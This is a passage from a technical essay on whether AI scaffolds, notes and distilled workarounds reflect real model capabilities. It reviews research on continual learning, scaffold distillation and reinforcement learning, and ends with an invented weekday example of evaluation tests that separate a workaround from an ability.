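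The calculation shows that the notes would fit, but not that the model could use them well. ezyang's *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* draws a comparison with an experienced engineer who joins a large company to lead a project. The engineer starts by reading code, talking to people and doing small tasks, and can learn some things only by releasing a feature and seeing what happens. ezyang expects progress on longer programming tasks to depart from its trend when they need more context than a scaffold can supply on the fly. The forecast has no data behind it, but it identifies the kind of job where notes should fail first.

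### What the labs are paying for

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, he argued, human-level AI is not imminent, because people don't need to rehearse every piece of software before they start work.

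Patel accepts that teaching a model to use browsers and other common tools once is more efficient than having every copy learn separately, but says most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody would build a separate training program for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

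Others reply that the companies only need to train a model to do AI research, and that it will then discover how to make models learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. He also asks why a company with that plan would teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

The argument is better evidence about models in 2025 than about what models can ever do. A company that expected models to learn on the job within three years might still buy training environments to sell better products in the meantime. A company unsure which approach would work might pursue both. Patel himself expected gradual progress, with something companies would call continual learning in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years after that.

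The macrophage example is more persuasive than the spending. A written description of how two kinds of dot differ may leave out what an experienced observer sees, so this sort of skill is hard to convey in notes. But a scaffold could store labelled pictures as well as words, and a laboratory could test whether that would be enough.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, compares written instructions with changes to a model's weights. The researchers tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave the model new material in stages and, after each stage, tested it on that stage and on earlier and later ones.

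Two of the methods leave the weights alone. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a written playbook by adding and dropping entries. Four methods retrain all the weights:

- SFT trains the model on examples of correct answers.
- SDFT adds a pull towards the model's own previous behaviour.
- GRPO is reinforcement learning that rewards the better of the model's own attempts.
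- SDPO trains the model to prefer its better attempts to its worse ones.

The last two methods compress text. Cartridges turns it into a trained set of stored activations, and In-place TTT changes some weights for the duration of one input.

| What changed | Task | Written instructions | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Using tools, then finance questions, then biology | GEPA rose by almost 40 per cent on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three |
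| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GEPA learned the most, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average and kept the unchanged facts |
| A slow trend | Predicting from annual reports whether a share price would rise | GEPA and ACE got worse on later years | SDFT reached about 62 per cent on later years; GRPO got worse |
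| The results of the agent's own actions | Chains of linked steps in a Gmail-like app | ACE raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent | SFT raised the small model's from 0 to 40 per cent |

The researchers conclude that continual learning involves several abilities, because different kinds of change require different kinds of update. A method that protects old knowledge helps when a system moves between subjects, but may hinder it when a fact has changed. Reinforcement learning did well when corrections were clear but badly on share prices, where a correct guess may be luck. The researchers also conclude that written instructions alone are not enough in most settings.

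Some of the details are less certain than that summary. Many of the supposed changes in the original Wikipedia test were only edits to formatting or wording. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 in that test, which suggested that it was damaging existing knowledge, but the loss disappeared when the researchers removed those edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT still failed to learn the new facts, while SDPO improved from 0.17 to about 0.22 and GRPO also improved to about 0.22.

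The share-price result could be luck. Each year had only 50 test reports, and near the end of the sequence only one later year remained to predict. A score of 62 per cent on one year is 31 correct answers out of 50, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time.

The app results don't show whether notes or training worked better, because the playbook helped a 32-billion-parameter model and the training helped an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model also learned by copying a stronger agent's successful runs rather than from its own experience. Both methods worked much less well on longer chains, and even after training the smaller model completed only 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains.

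Alex suggests that stored activations can act like new weights. Cartridges trains stored activations and leaves the weights unchanged. This kept the model fairly stable but did little to teach it new tasks. The result is only weak evidence against Alex's suggestion, because the model was small and Cartridges is just one way to produce stored activations.

No task in the comparison required the model to form a new system of concepts, so the results don't test Byrnes's main claim. They do count against the idea that written instructions will easily handle everyday change, at least for GEPA and ACE with a small model.

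### Turning a document into weight changes

Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana introduced in February 2026, puts a document's content into a model's weights without the separate training run this usually requires. It builds on LoRA, an efficient way to adjust a model by adding a small correction to its original weights. For example, a grid of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can correct it with two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which contain only 65,536 numbers in total but produce a full-sized grid when multiplied.

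Normally, training adjusts those numbers over many steps. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, that has learned to predict roughly what values training would reach. The hypernetwork takes in the document and produces the correction almost at once. The model can then use the document without having it in the context window.

A commenter cited this as evidence that language models are overcoming their disadvantage in continual learning. Byrnes thought it was a cool idea but not real continual learning. The weights do change, so his objection must be about what the changes achieve. By his standard, a system has to keep building on what it has learned and work out things nobody has shown it. Installing the contents of a document does neither. It is also unclear whether a hypernetwork could produce a useful correction for a subject unlike anything in its training.

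Each update can also damage what earlier ones stored. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model retained 19.3 per cent of its first task after five later updates. Rehearsing old material alongside the new raised this to 84.8 per cent. But after a sequence of rehearsed updates, the model recalled only 31.0 per cent of 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2 per cent when it trained on all of them at once. The researchers estimate that smaller models could never store more than about 2.3 to 3.4 times the first task's worth of material this way, however many updates they received.

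*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on Qwen3 models that learned 20 facts one after another. The models were better at using a fact to answer new questions when training stated it in varied ways than when training repeated the same sentence. A model can therefore store a sentence in its weights without being able to do much with it, and critics make the same complaint about notes.

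Some designs confine new knowledge to a separate part of the network. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared LoRA with a built-in memory that a model consults when it meets particular short sequences of tokens. Over seven tasks, writing only to the memory disturbed the rest of the model two to four times less than LoRA did, but the model learned the new material less well. Titans, a Google design that preceded Hope, also has a separate memory, whose weights change when the input is surprising. The largest version tested had only 760 million parameters.

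Weight changes also cost more to deploy than notes. A company can run many customers' requests together on one model because they all use the same weights. Sharing a model this way becomes much harder if each customer's copy has learned something different. Notes avoid this problem because they are only extra text for the same model to read.

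## What follows when a workaround is trained into the model

Developers can train a model on the behavior its scaffold produces, hoping it will then do the same without the scaffold. If this works, a critic can no longer object that the ability belongs to the surrounding program. But success could mean either that the model already had nearly everything it needed or that training gave it something new.

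### Ingredients and products

In a 2026 online exchange, one participant argued that language models can already make each of the mental moves expected of a smart person, and can make two or three in a row, but fail to keep making the right move at the right time. The participant argued that a scaffold ought to fix this, for example by having a second copy of the model check for known kinds of mistakes.

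Another participant concluded more narrowly that a model may carry out a step well when prompted but fail to recognise on its own that the step is needed. If a thin scaffold can produce the behaviour, the model is evidently capable of it, so developers can train the model to do it by default. One example is the programming models that counted letters perfectly when asked to use Python but failed when the question didn't mention it.

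A critic replied that this is like looking for lost keys under the streetlight, because the steps we notice in ourselves or in a model's output are a small part of thinking. Most of it happens in little leaps that the thinker cannot inspect. On this view, a model trained on visible steps learns to reproduce the products of good thinking, but not the process behind them.

The first participant admitted surprise that scaffolds had not already solved the problem. The reply was that even a tiny missing connection stays missing until somebody trains it into the model, and developers have barely started looking for all the behaviours worth adding. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on training that nobody has done yet.

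### How to remove a scaffold

*Distillation* means training a model to produce directly what it, or another system, first produced with more steps or aids. For a scaffold, it usually goes like this:

1. Run the model with the scaffold on a set of training tasks.
2. Keep the runs that succeeded.
3. Delete the scaffold's help from the record, and train the model to give the same outputs without it.
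4. Remove the scaffold and test the model on new tasks.

*SIRI* (2026) closely follows this method. Its agent uses a library of written skills, and training uses only the runs in which those skills improved the result. The model learns to take the same actions without the skill text, and the researchers then discard the library.

Testing on new tasks matters because a model could pass the old ones from memory. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) uses separate tasks for training, for choosing which version to keep, and for the final test. It compares the trained model working without the learned skills to the original model working with them. If the two score the same, training has fully replaced the skills on those tasks.

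A model can also learn to rely on help it no longer has. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, found that models trained in the usual way still referred to the deleted instructions in 12.2 to 46.0 per cent of test runs. Their method removed most of these references without reducing success. *EvoIn* (2026) addresses the problem by rewriting the runs before training so that each decision reads as the agent's own reasoning.

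### Chess without search

The idea of training a workaround into the model is older than language-model agents. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero combine a network with a program that searches through possible continuations of the game. The system plays against itself using the search, and the network learns to predict which moves the search selected and which side won. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples.

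In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish, the strongest chess program, and measured how much of a search-based system's strength remains without the search. A player with a 400-point Elo lead should win about 91 per cent of the points.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
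| AlphaZero's move-choosing network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero's position-judging network | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero's networks learned from 44 million games, yet the better one was still 478 points weaker without search. The transformer learned from 15.3 billion moves, each labelled with Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people online. It cannot have done this by memorising positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a new one and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles began from a position in its training data.

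The transformer still fell 412 points short of its teacher, and it had trouble finishing won games. It often rated several moves as almost certain to win, and with no memory of its plan, it could keep switching between them. The researchers had to bring back a little of the search to cover what distillation had missed. When the transformer rated its five best moves all at least 99 per cent certain to win, they had Stockfish confirm this and choose the move.

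### Multiplication without the working

Deng, Choi and Shieber did something similar with written steps in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). They trained GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to write out long multiplication in full. Then they deleted the working a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training until only the question and answer were left. They also tried this with the larger Mistral 7B on school word problems.

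| Task | Trained on answers only | After gradual removal | Writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two four-digit numbers | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Two nine-digit numbers | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Word problems (Mistral 7B) | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Writing out the steps to multiply two nine-digit numbers had taken about 246 tokens, so the model became 11 times faster without them. With 11-digit numbers it could not learn to do without all the steps, but by still writing some of them it stayed above 70 per cent accuracy at four times the speed. The training worked less well on word problems. Another model, Phi-3, improved only from 28 to 31 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when it wrote out the steps. Word problems may be harder because the model must also work out which steps to take, whereas long multiplication follows the same steps every time.

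In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two networks of the same two-layer design on the same four-digit multiplication problems. The one trained on answers alone got less than 1 per cent right, and making it six times deeper did not help. The other was also shown the working, which was gradually removed during training, and it got every answer right.

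The directly trained network got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but never learned the middle ones. The units digit depends on a single product of two digits, while the fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products. Training had settled into a state from which no small change led to a method for collecting all the products. The successful network had found a method. Its first layer stores the products of pairs of digits, and its second layer collects those it needs.

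Bai and colleagues tested this explanation by training the two-layer network to predict the running total behind each digit as well as the answer. It then reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing any written steps. So the architecture did not cause the original failure, which agrees with the theory that circuits of fixed depth can multiply.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of integer multiplication to the custom of writing numbers in a line, which separates digits that have to be combined. It reports that a network with 321 parameters is enough when the products are laid out in a grid. But whoever chose the grid already knew how long multiplication works, so part of the method came from the designer.

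### Agents that lose their scaffold

An agent's scaffold is harder to train into a model than written steps alone because it also contains tools and rules. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Harness-Zero* with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. For each of three kinds of work, another model developed a specialised scaffold of instructions, notes, tools and automatic checks. The small model then worked through training tasks with only a command line, while GPT-5.6 Sol used the specialised scaffold's guidance to correct its moves before they took effect. After training on the corrected runs, the small model took the test with the command line alone.

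| Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | Using apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, command line only | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Before training, specialised scaffold | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| After training, command line only | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

Each test had 100 items or fewer and was run only once, so the model's lead over the scaffold in the first two columns could be luck. The evidence that training kept most of the scaffold's benefit is much stronger. Training worked least well in chemistry, where the task was to work out which substances react to make a given molecule. For this task, the scaffold had also supplied knowledge of reactions and a program for checking chemical notation. Ye and colleagues conclude that procedures are easier to train into a model than deep knowledge of a field.

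They also identified 28 habits that the untrained model showed on certain tasks only with the specialised scaffold. On average, the trained model showed these habits without the scaffold in 82.3 per cent of those tasks. It inspected a spreadsheet before editing in all 32 relevant cases, but fetched every page of an app's results in only 21 of 53. The untrained model had taken these steps when the scaffold prompted or forced it to, which supports the claim that a model may be able to perform a step but fail to do so at the right time.

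Training the workaround into the model is less simple than the online exchange suggested, though. In chemistry, training on the small model's own runs in the specialised scaffold left its score at 12 per cent, although this comparison kept failed runs too. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in that scaffold lowered the score to 3 per cent, because the small model kept calling tools it no longer had. Even when the reviewer had the correct answers, the score reached only 15 per cent. The successful version relied on corrections from a much stronger model, so it does not show that the small model already had everything it needed.

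*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for tiny transformers that completed nested brackets or solved box-pushing puzzles. Adding search programs around the transformers helped a great deal, but a network of the same size trained on records of the searches did hardly better than the original, even with more data and longer training. Larger networks caught up with the scaffolded system. A network of the original size could also learn a simpler scaffold that only deleted and rewrote recent symbols, at least on problems like those it had trained on.

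The same pattern appeared with Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. The largest scaffold called the model 85 times, first for 64 separate attempts and then to merge these in stages into one answer. This raised accuracy from about 31 to 43.6 per cent. A copy of the model trained to do all of this in a single call levelled off near 36 per cent. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, though it would presumably have been better at mathematics anyway.

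Gai and colleagues also proved, under an unproven but widely believed assumption, that some scaffolds cannot be trained in. Suppose the model only answers whether a one-way street leads directly from one place to another, and a program uses those answers to explore the map. With *N* places, the program needs at most *N*² questions to decide whether a route exists. If NL is not contained in TC⁰, which is the assumption, no transformer of fixed depth that is limited to roughly log *n* written steps can decide this for every map. But their trained networks wrote out long records of the search, so the theorem does not directly explain why they failed.

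Model size may account for much of the difference between the two sets of results. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) found that ordinary training on a model's own runs could make its scaffold removable, depending on the model's size. It included a placebo, training on runs with shuffled answers, to check that any improvement came from the content of the runs.

Once a model has learned to do what a scaffold did for it, restoring the scaffold can make its answers worse. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), a model learned to compare possible criminal charges in legal cases on its own. With the scaffold back in place, retrieved examples led the model towards obvious but wrong charges.

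### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Distillation needs a system that already produces good outputs. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful attempts more likely, so one could argue that it only leads the model to use its existing abilities more often.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

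Training can raise a model's average success on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0. Average success on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

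The original models might have been guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind their rare correct answers. On the hardest school problems that each model could solve, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning had not taught the models new ways of reasoning, but that distillation from a stronger model could.

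A 2025 rebuttal, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued for counting only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It concluded that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning.

Later experiments found cases in which training expanded the set of problems a model could solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while others it had been able to solve became unsolvable. However, 256 failures do not prove that a problem was impossible for the model. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256, and might succeed in the next 256 without any training. A second experiment provides better evidence. Training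 only on problems the model had failed eight times out of eight raised the share of all problems solved within 256 attempts above the original model's.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found no such growth when the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, but reinforcement learning applied straight after general training improved results both with one attempt and with 32. Even so, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a reversal, since some of those that Yue and colleagues saw appeared only with hundreds.

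*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) could reconcile these findings. Its experiments suggest that a model's internal representations hardly change during reinforcement learning, so it improves mostly on easy problems. The model can also learn hard problems, but it forgets some easy ones in the process, and on subjects where it trained heavily, this forgetting hides the gain. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems at risk are those the original model rarely solves, and protects them by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sceptics on arithmetic, where training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of errors.

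The evidence no longer supports the claim that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model can do, but it does suggest that ordinary training of this kind mostly makes rare successes common. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires reliable success. By that standard, making a rare success reliable creates a capability, unless a scaffold with a checker had already made the model reliable.

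Scaffolds may help with the remaining problems, where every attempt fails and training has no success to strengthen. *SkillScaffold* (2026) gives the model written skills during training, mainly on problems where all its unaided attempts were wrong, and success on these rose by 21.1 percentage points. On problems where the skills had once helped, the unaided performance of later versions of the model rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points across four benchmarks. But those were training problems, so the gains may not carry over to new ones.

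### What a trained-in skill is evidence of

Successful distillation is most informative about the architecture. If a network multiplies nine-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, its architecture can't be the reason similar networks fail at that length. The result doesn't extend to every length, as the trouble with 11-digit numbers shows. Failed distillation is much weaker evidence, because the training method may be at fault, as it was for the two-layer network that failed at multiplication.

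Training a workaround into a model doesn't show that the model had the ability, or nearly had it, beforehand. Bai and colleagues' network started with random weights, and nobody would say that it could already multiply. It is more reasonable to infer earlier ability when the model learned from its own successful runs, needed few of them and had sometimes succeeded unaided. A model that inspects a spreadsheet whenever it gets a short reminder probably lacked only the habit, while one that needed billions of labelled chess moves lacked much more.

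The length of a scaffold's code is a poor guide to how much the scaffold contributes. A program that explores a street map takes only a few lines of code, yet it does nearly all of the route-finding, while the model only looks up single streets.

Distillation doesn't show whether a model could have devised the procedure itself, or whether it would manage in a field for which nobody has built a scaffold. Training a model in one workaround after another may also have limits. When Ye and colleagues trained a single model on all three kinds of work, it averaged 35.8 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent for three separate specialist models, though the researchers expect more data to narrow the gap. The experiments also don't answer the critic's point about hidden leaps, because somebody could supply a procedure, a teacher or an answer key for every task in them.

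## Tests that separate a workaround from a capability

Evaluators can learn a good deal about what a model can do by changing the task or the scaffold and checking how its answers change, which takes less time and effort than training the model on its scaffolded runs. They can alter the task's rules, make the task larger, embed it in another task, or leave the system to notice that it needs the ability. They can also weaken the scaffold and find out who put the task-specific knowledge into it.

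### An invented example: finding a weekday

Suppose today is Wednesday 7 October 2026, and someone asks which weekday comes *N* days later. For *N* = 100 the answer is Friday, because 100 days are 14 weeks and two days. Imagine a model that can only guess when it has to answer at once about a date more than a week away, so it is right one time in seven, or 14 per cent. An engineer could help it in three ways:

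- *A stored calendar.* The scaffold holds a list of the 3,372 dates from tomorrow to the end of 2035, each with its weekday. It goes to the *N*th row and puts the weekday into the prompt.
- *Written steps.* A standing instruction tells the model to write out the days one at a time until it reaches *N*. Each line is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent.
- *A program.* The engineer's function adds *N* to the number of the starting day, divides by seven and turns the remainder into a weekday.

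The calendar and the program run only when a question contains the word "weekday". For *N* = 100, both are always right, and the written steps are right about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Every figure for these systems follows from these assumptions, and none has been measured.

### Changing the rules

Transfer tests measure how well a method works beyond the cases its designers had in mind. The evaluator changes a fact that stored answers depend on but keeps the structure of the problem. Suppose the week has nine days, with Marketday and Restday after Sunday, and the question lists all nine in order. A hundred days is now 11 weeks and one day, so the day a hundred days after a Wednesday is a Thursday. The calendar and the engineer's program still give Friday. The model that counts in writing goes through nine names instead of seven and does as well as before.

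The result depends on *N*. Starting from a Wednesday, both kinds of week give the same answer for the first four days, so an evaluator who tried only those would think that the calendar and the program had adapted. Over a long run of dates, the two weeks agree on seven days in every 63, so both aids would score 11 per cent even though neither is adjusted for the new week.

Failure on an altered task can mislead too, because the new version may be harder for some unrelated reason. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?" It got 92 per cent right for intervals of up to a week. It did worse on sums of the same size posed as plain arithmetic, such as (5 + 3) mod 7, which means the remainder after dividing 5 + 3 by seven. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally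 Linear* (2024) similarly reports that two models could do the weekday sums but had only trivial accuracy on the plain versions.

Perhaps these models can add around a cycle only when the cycle is familiar, or perhaps the notation caused their errors. An evaluator could test this by describing an invented cycle of seven things in ordinary words. If the models added correctly around that cycle, the notation would be the cause of the earlier errors.

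### Making the task larger

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn studied a similar problem in people, whose mental procedures nobody can inspect. He asked when we can take literally the idea that thinking is computation. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also run the same program, even on different hardware, as a participant explains in the online discussion *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*. To tell the two apart, psychologists compare how response times and errors vary with the question.

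Here is how that would work for three people who all give correct weekdays:

| Method | Steps for *N* = 10 | Steps for *N* = 1,000 | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on one day at a time | 10 | 1,000 | A day early or late, more often as *N* grows |
| Dividing by seven and counting on the remainder | A few | A few more | Any day of the week |
| Looking at a calendar | 1 | 1 | The same wrong answer every time for a misprinted date |

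The three are weakly equivalent as long as *N* stays within the calendar's range and nobody makes a mistake. An observer could still tell which person is counting by timing all three.

Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, also wanted to separate a mind's fixed capacities, which he called its functional architecture, from the procedures it assembles for a particular occasion. According to LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, the architecture supplies the primitive operations that procedures are made from, and a researcher needs behavioural evidence before calling an operation primitive. Pylyshyn's criterion is that goals, beliefs and knowledge cannot influence a fixed function. Some optical illusions fit this description, since two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them the same.

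In the invented example, the program divides by seven even when the question says that a week has nine days, so it behaves like a fixed function. When the model counts in writing, it adjusts to the nine days. A primitive ability can therefore be less adaptable than a procedure assembled from other abilities, and a failure to transfer is not a sign that the system is using a workaround.

Pylyshyn's method needs adjusting for language models. One forward pass takes about the same time whether *N* is 3 or 300, so the speed of a direct answer doesn't show how the network computed it. Behavioural evidence about direct answers has to come from mistakes. When a system writes out intermediate steps or uses tools, an evaluator can count tokens and tool calls instead of measuring time.

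Feucht and colleagues' results show how informative mistakes can be. They numbered the days from Monday and the months from January, so that "six months after August" becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and compared Llama's accuracy for totals that stayed within one cycle with its accuracy for totals that ran into the next:

| Task | Total within the first cycle | In the second cycle | In the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
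| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Hours of the day | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

A model that moved round a circle of months would be no less accurate on "four months after November" than on "four months after January". But Llama's accuracy drops whenever the count passes December. This suggests that it adds the number of months to the starting month's number, then converts the total into a month.

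The essay *place of time in cognition* (2020) notes that researchers still dispute what reaction times reveal about people, who may slow down over a large number simply out of caution. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither processing times nor people's reports of their own thinking can decide between rival computational accounts, unless the states in those accounts correspond to types of brain state. It concludes that the study of mental procedures and the study of the brain have to proceed together.

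Feucht and colleagues copied part of Llama's internal activity from one question into another. When they copied activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February, the month corresponding to 14, about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. Activity from "six months after August" tended to make it answer 14 to an unrelated sum. When Llama had given the wrong month, activity copied from that question still produced the correct total 63 per cent of the time. So the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month, which nobody could have known from the wrong answer alone.

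In the invented example, the growth test reverses the result of the transfer test. At *N* = 10,000 the model has to write 10,000 lines, and its chance of making no errors is about one in 22,000, so its answers are no better than guesses. The stored calendar runs out in 2035. The program needs only a few operations, as it did for 100 days. Counting in writing is still a general method, but it is inefficient, like insertion sort.

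### Hiding the task inside another one

A clinic gives a patient an injection on Wednesday 7 October 2026 and plans the second for 101 days later. The clinic closes at weekends and moves any weekend appointment to the following Monday. How many days will there be between the injections? The 101st day is a Saturday, so the answer is 103.

The problem doesn't contain the word "weekday", so neither the calendar nor the engineer's program starts. Without them, the model guesses the day and is right 14 per cent of the time. The prompt always includes the instruction to count, so the model that counts in writing still succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

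To solve the clinic problem, the system has to notice that it needs a weekday and then use the weekday in a longer piece of reasoning. An evaluator can test these separately with two more versions of the problem. One adds the sentence "First find the weekday on which the second injection is due", and the other states that the day is a Saturday. If the added sentence is enough, the system had the ability but didn't recognise when to use it, as when ChatGPT's Voice mode failed to pass on the "seventeen" question. If only stating the day helps, the system cannot find weekdays reliably. If neither helps, the difficulty lies in the rest of the problem.

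The model that counts in writing seems to notice unprompted that it needs a weekday, but a standing instruction may have reminded it. A model that ignores a tool may not have needed it, so only questions it would get wrong without the tool are informative.

Computer science offers a way to think about how well a workaround fits into larger tasks. *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* (Felleisen, 1991) judges whether one programming language is more expressive than another by how much of a program someone has to rewrite when a feature is missing. Comparing what the languages can compute would not distinguish them, because nearly all of them can compute everything that any computer can.

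Some missing features hardly matter. If a programming language has no command for "repeat these steps until the condition holds", a programmer can write "do these steps, then keep doing them while the condition doesn't hold" in its place, and the rest of the program stays the same.

A missing ability to change stored values causes much more trouble. Felleisen describes a program that handles transactions and counts them. If the language allows stored values to change, the procedure that handles a transaction can keep a private counter and add one each time it runs, and no other part of the program has to handle the count. Without changeable values, the programmer has to edit every place that uses the procedure so that it passes in the current count, receives the new count along with the result, and separates the two.

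Under Felleisen's definition, a smaller language can express a feature if there is a translation that removes the feature, leaves every other construct unchanged, and produces a program that finishes if and only if the original does. In a stricter version, the translation must replace each use of the feature with the same template. Without such restrictions, any universal language could express any feature, because a programmer could encode the whole program as a number and write an interpreter for it.

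He also proved that if adding a feature makes two previously interchangeable pieces of code behave differently, no template can reproduce that feature. For example, calling a procedure twice and ignoring the first result is normally the same as calling it once, but if the language lets procedures change stored values, the first call can alter what the second one does.

This applies to AI only by analogy. A calculator resembles the local replacement, since the system can call it wherever it needs a sum and carry on as before. Notes that stand in for lasting memory resemble the transaction counter, because the scaffold has to supply them at the start of every task and collect new ones at the end. An evaluator could test a workaround this way by adding it to several existing systems and recording how many other parts of each one need to change.

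The analogy fails in at least two ways. Replacing one command in a program leaves the meaning of the others intact, but adding a sentence to a prompt can change how a model does something unrelated. Felleisen could also prove that no local replacement exists, while an evaluator can only report that nobody has found one. Extensive changes elsewhere burden the people who build the system and suggest that the model is missing something, but the system may still work, just as a program that passes its counter around still counts correctly.

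Felleisen conjectured that programs in less expressive languages contain more repeated patterns, which make it harder to see what the programs are for. This conjecture may apply to scaffolds better than his theorems do. A scaffold that repeats the same reminder in every prompt, for example, contains such a pattern.

### Weakening the aid and finding out who made it

An evaluator can take an aid away in stages, first shortening the instructions, then deleting the worked examples, then making the tool fail some of the time, and finally removing everything. The change in score at each stage shows how much the system depended on what was just taken away.

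If the evaluator removes the calendar or the program, the imagined model guesses and scores 14 per cent. For the written steps, the result depends on what we count as the aid. Suppose the evaluator deletes the instruction but lets the model write, and the model still counts without being told to in 80 per cent of cases and guesses in the rest. Its score falls only from 90 to about 75 per cent. If the evaluator also forbids writing, the score falls to 14 per cent. Deleting the instruction helps show whether the model needs to be told how to find a weekday, and forbidding writing as well helps show whether it can find one in a single pass.

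Suddenly removing a tool can make a model look worse than it is, because a model that has always had the tool may keep calling it after it is gone. Ye and colleagues' small model did this with chemistry tools.

An evaluator can find out who supplied the knowledge by listing every task-specific item in the scaffold and noting its source. Whoever made the calendar supplied 3,372 answers. The engineer's program contains the length of the week and the idea of using remainders, while the instruction to count contains only a simple method. If the scaffold provides only a Python interpreter and the model writes the function itself, the method comes from the model, which can replace seven with nine when the question requires it.

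One quick test is to put the same scaffold around a weaker model. If the weaker model does equally well, the scaffold is probably responsible for most of the performance. The engineer's program would work equally well with a weaker model, since the model only has to repeat the program's answer. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, because the weaker model may be bad at following the scaffold's instructions.

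The list covers only what people added after training. A model that writes a correct date function may have been trained on thousands of them, so a bare model can have had as much help from programmers as a scaffolded one. Tests that use invented rules, such as a nine-day week, reduce this problem because few programmers have published functions for them.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

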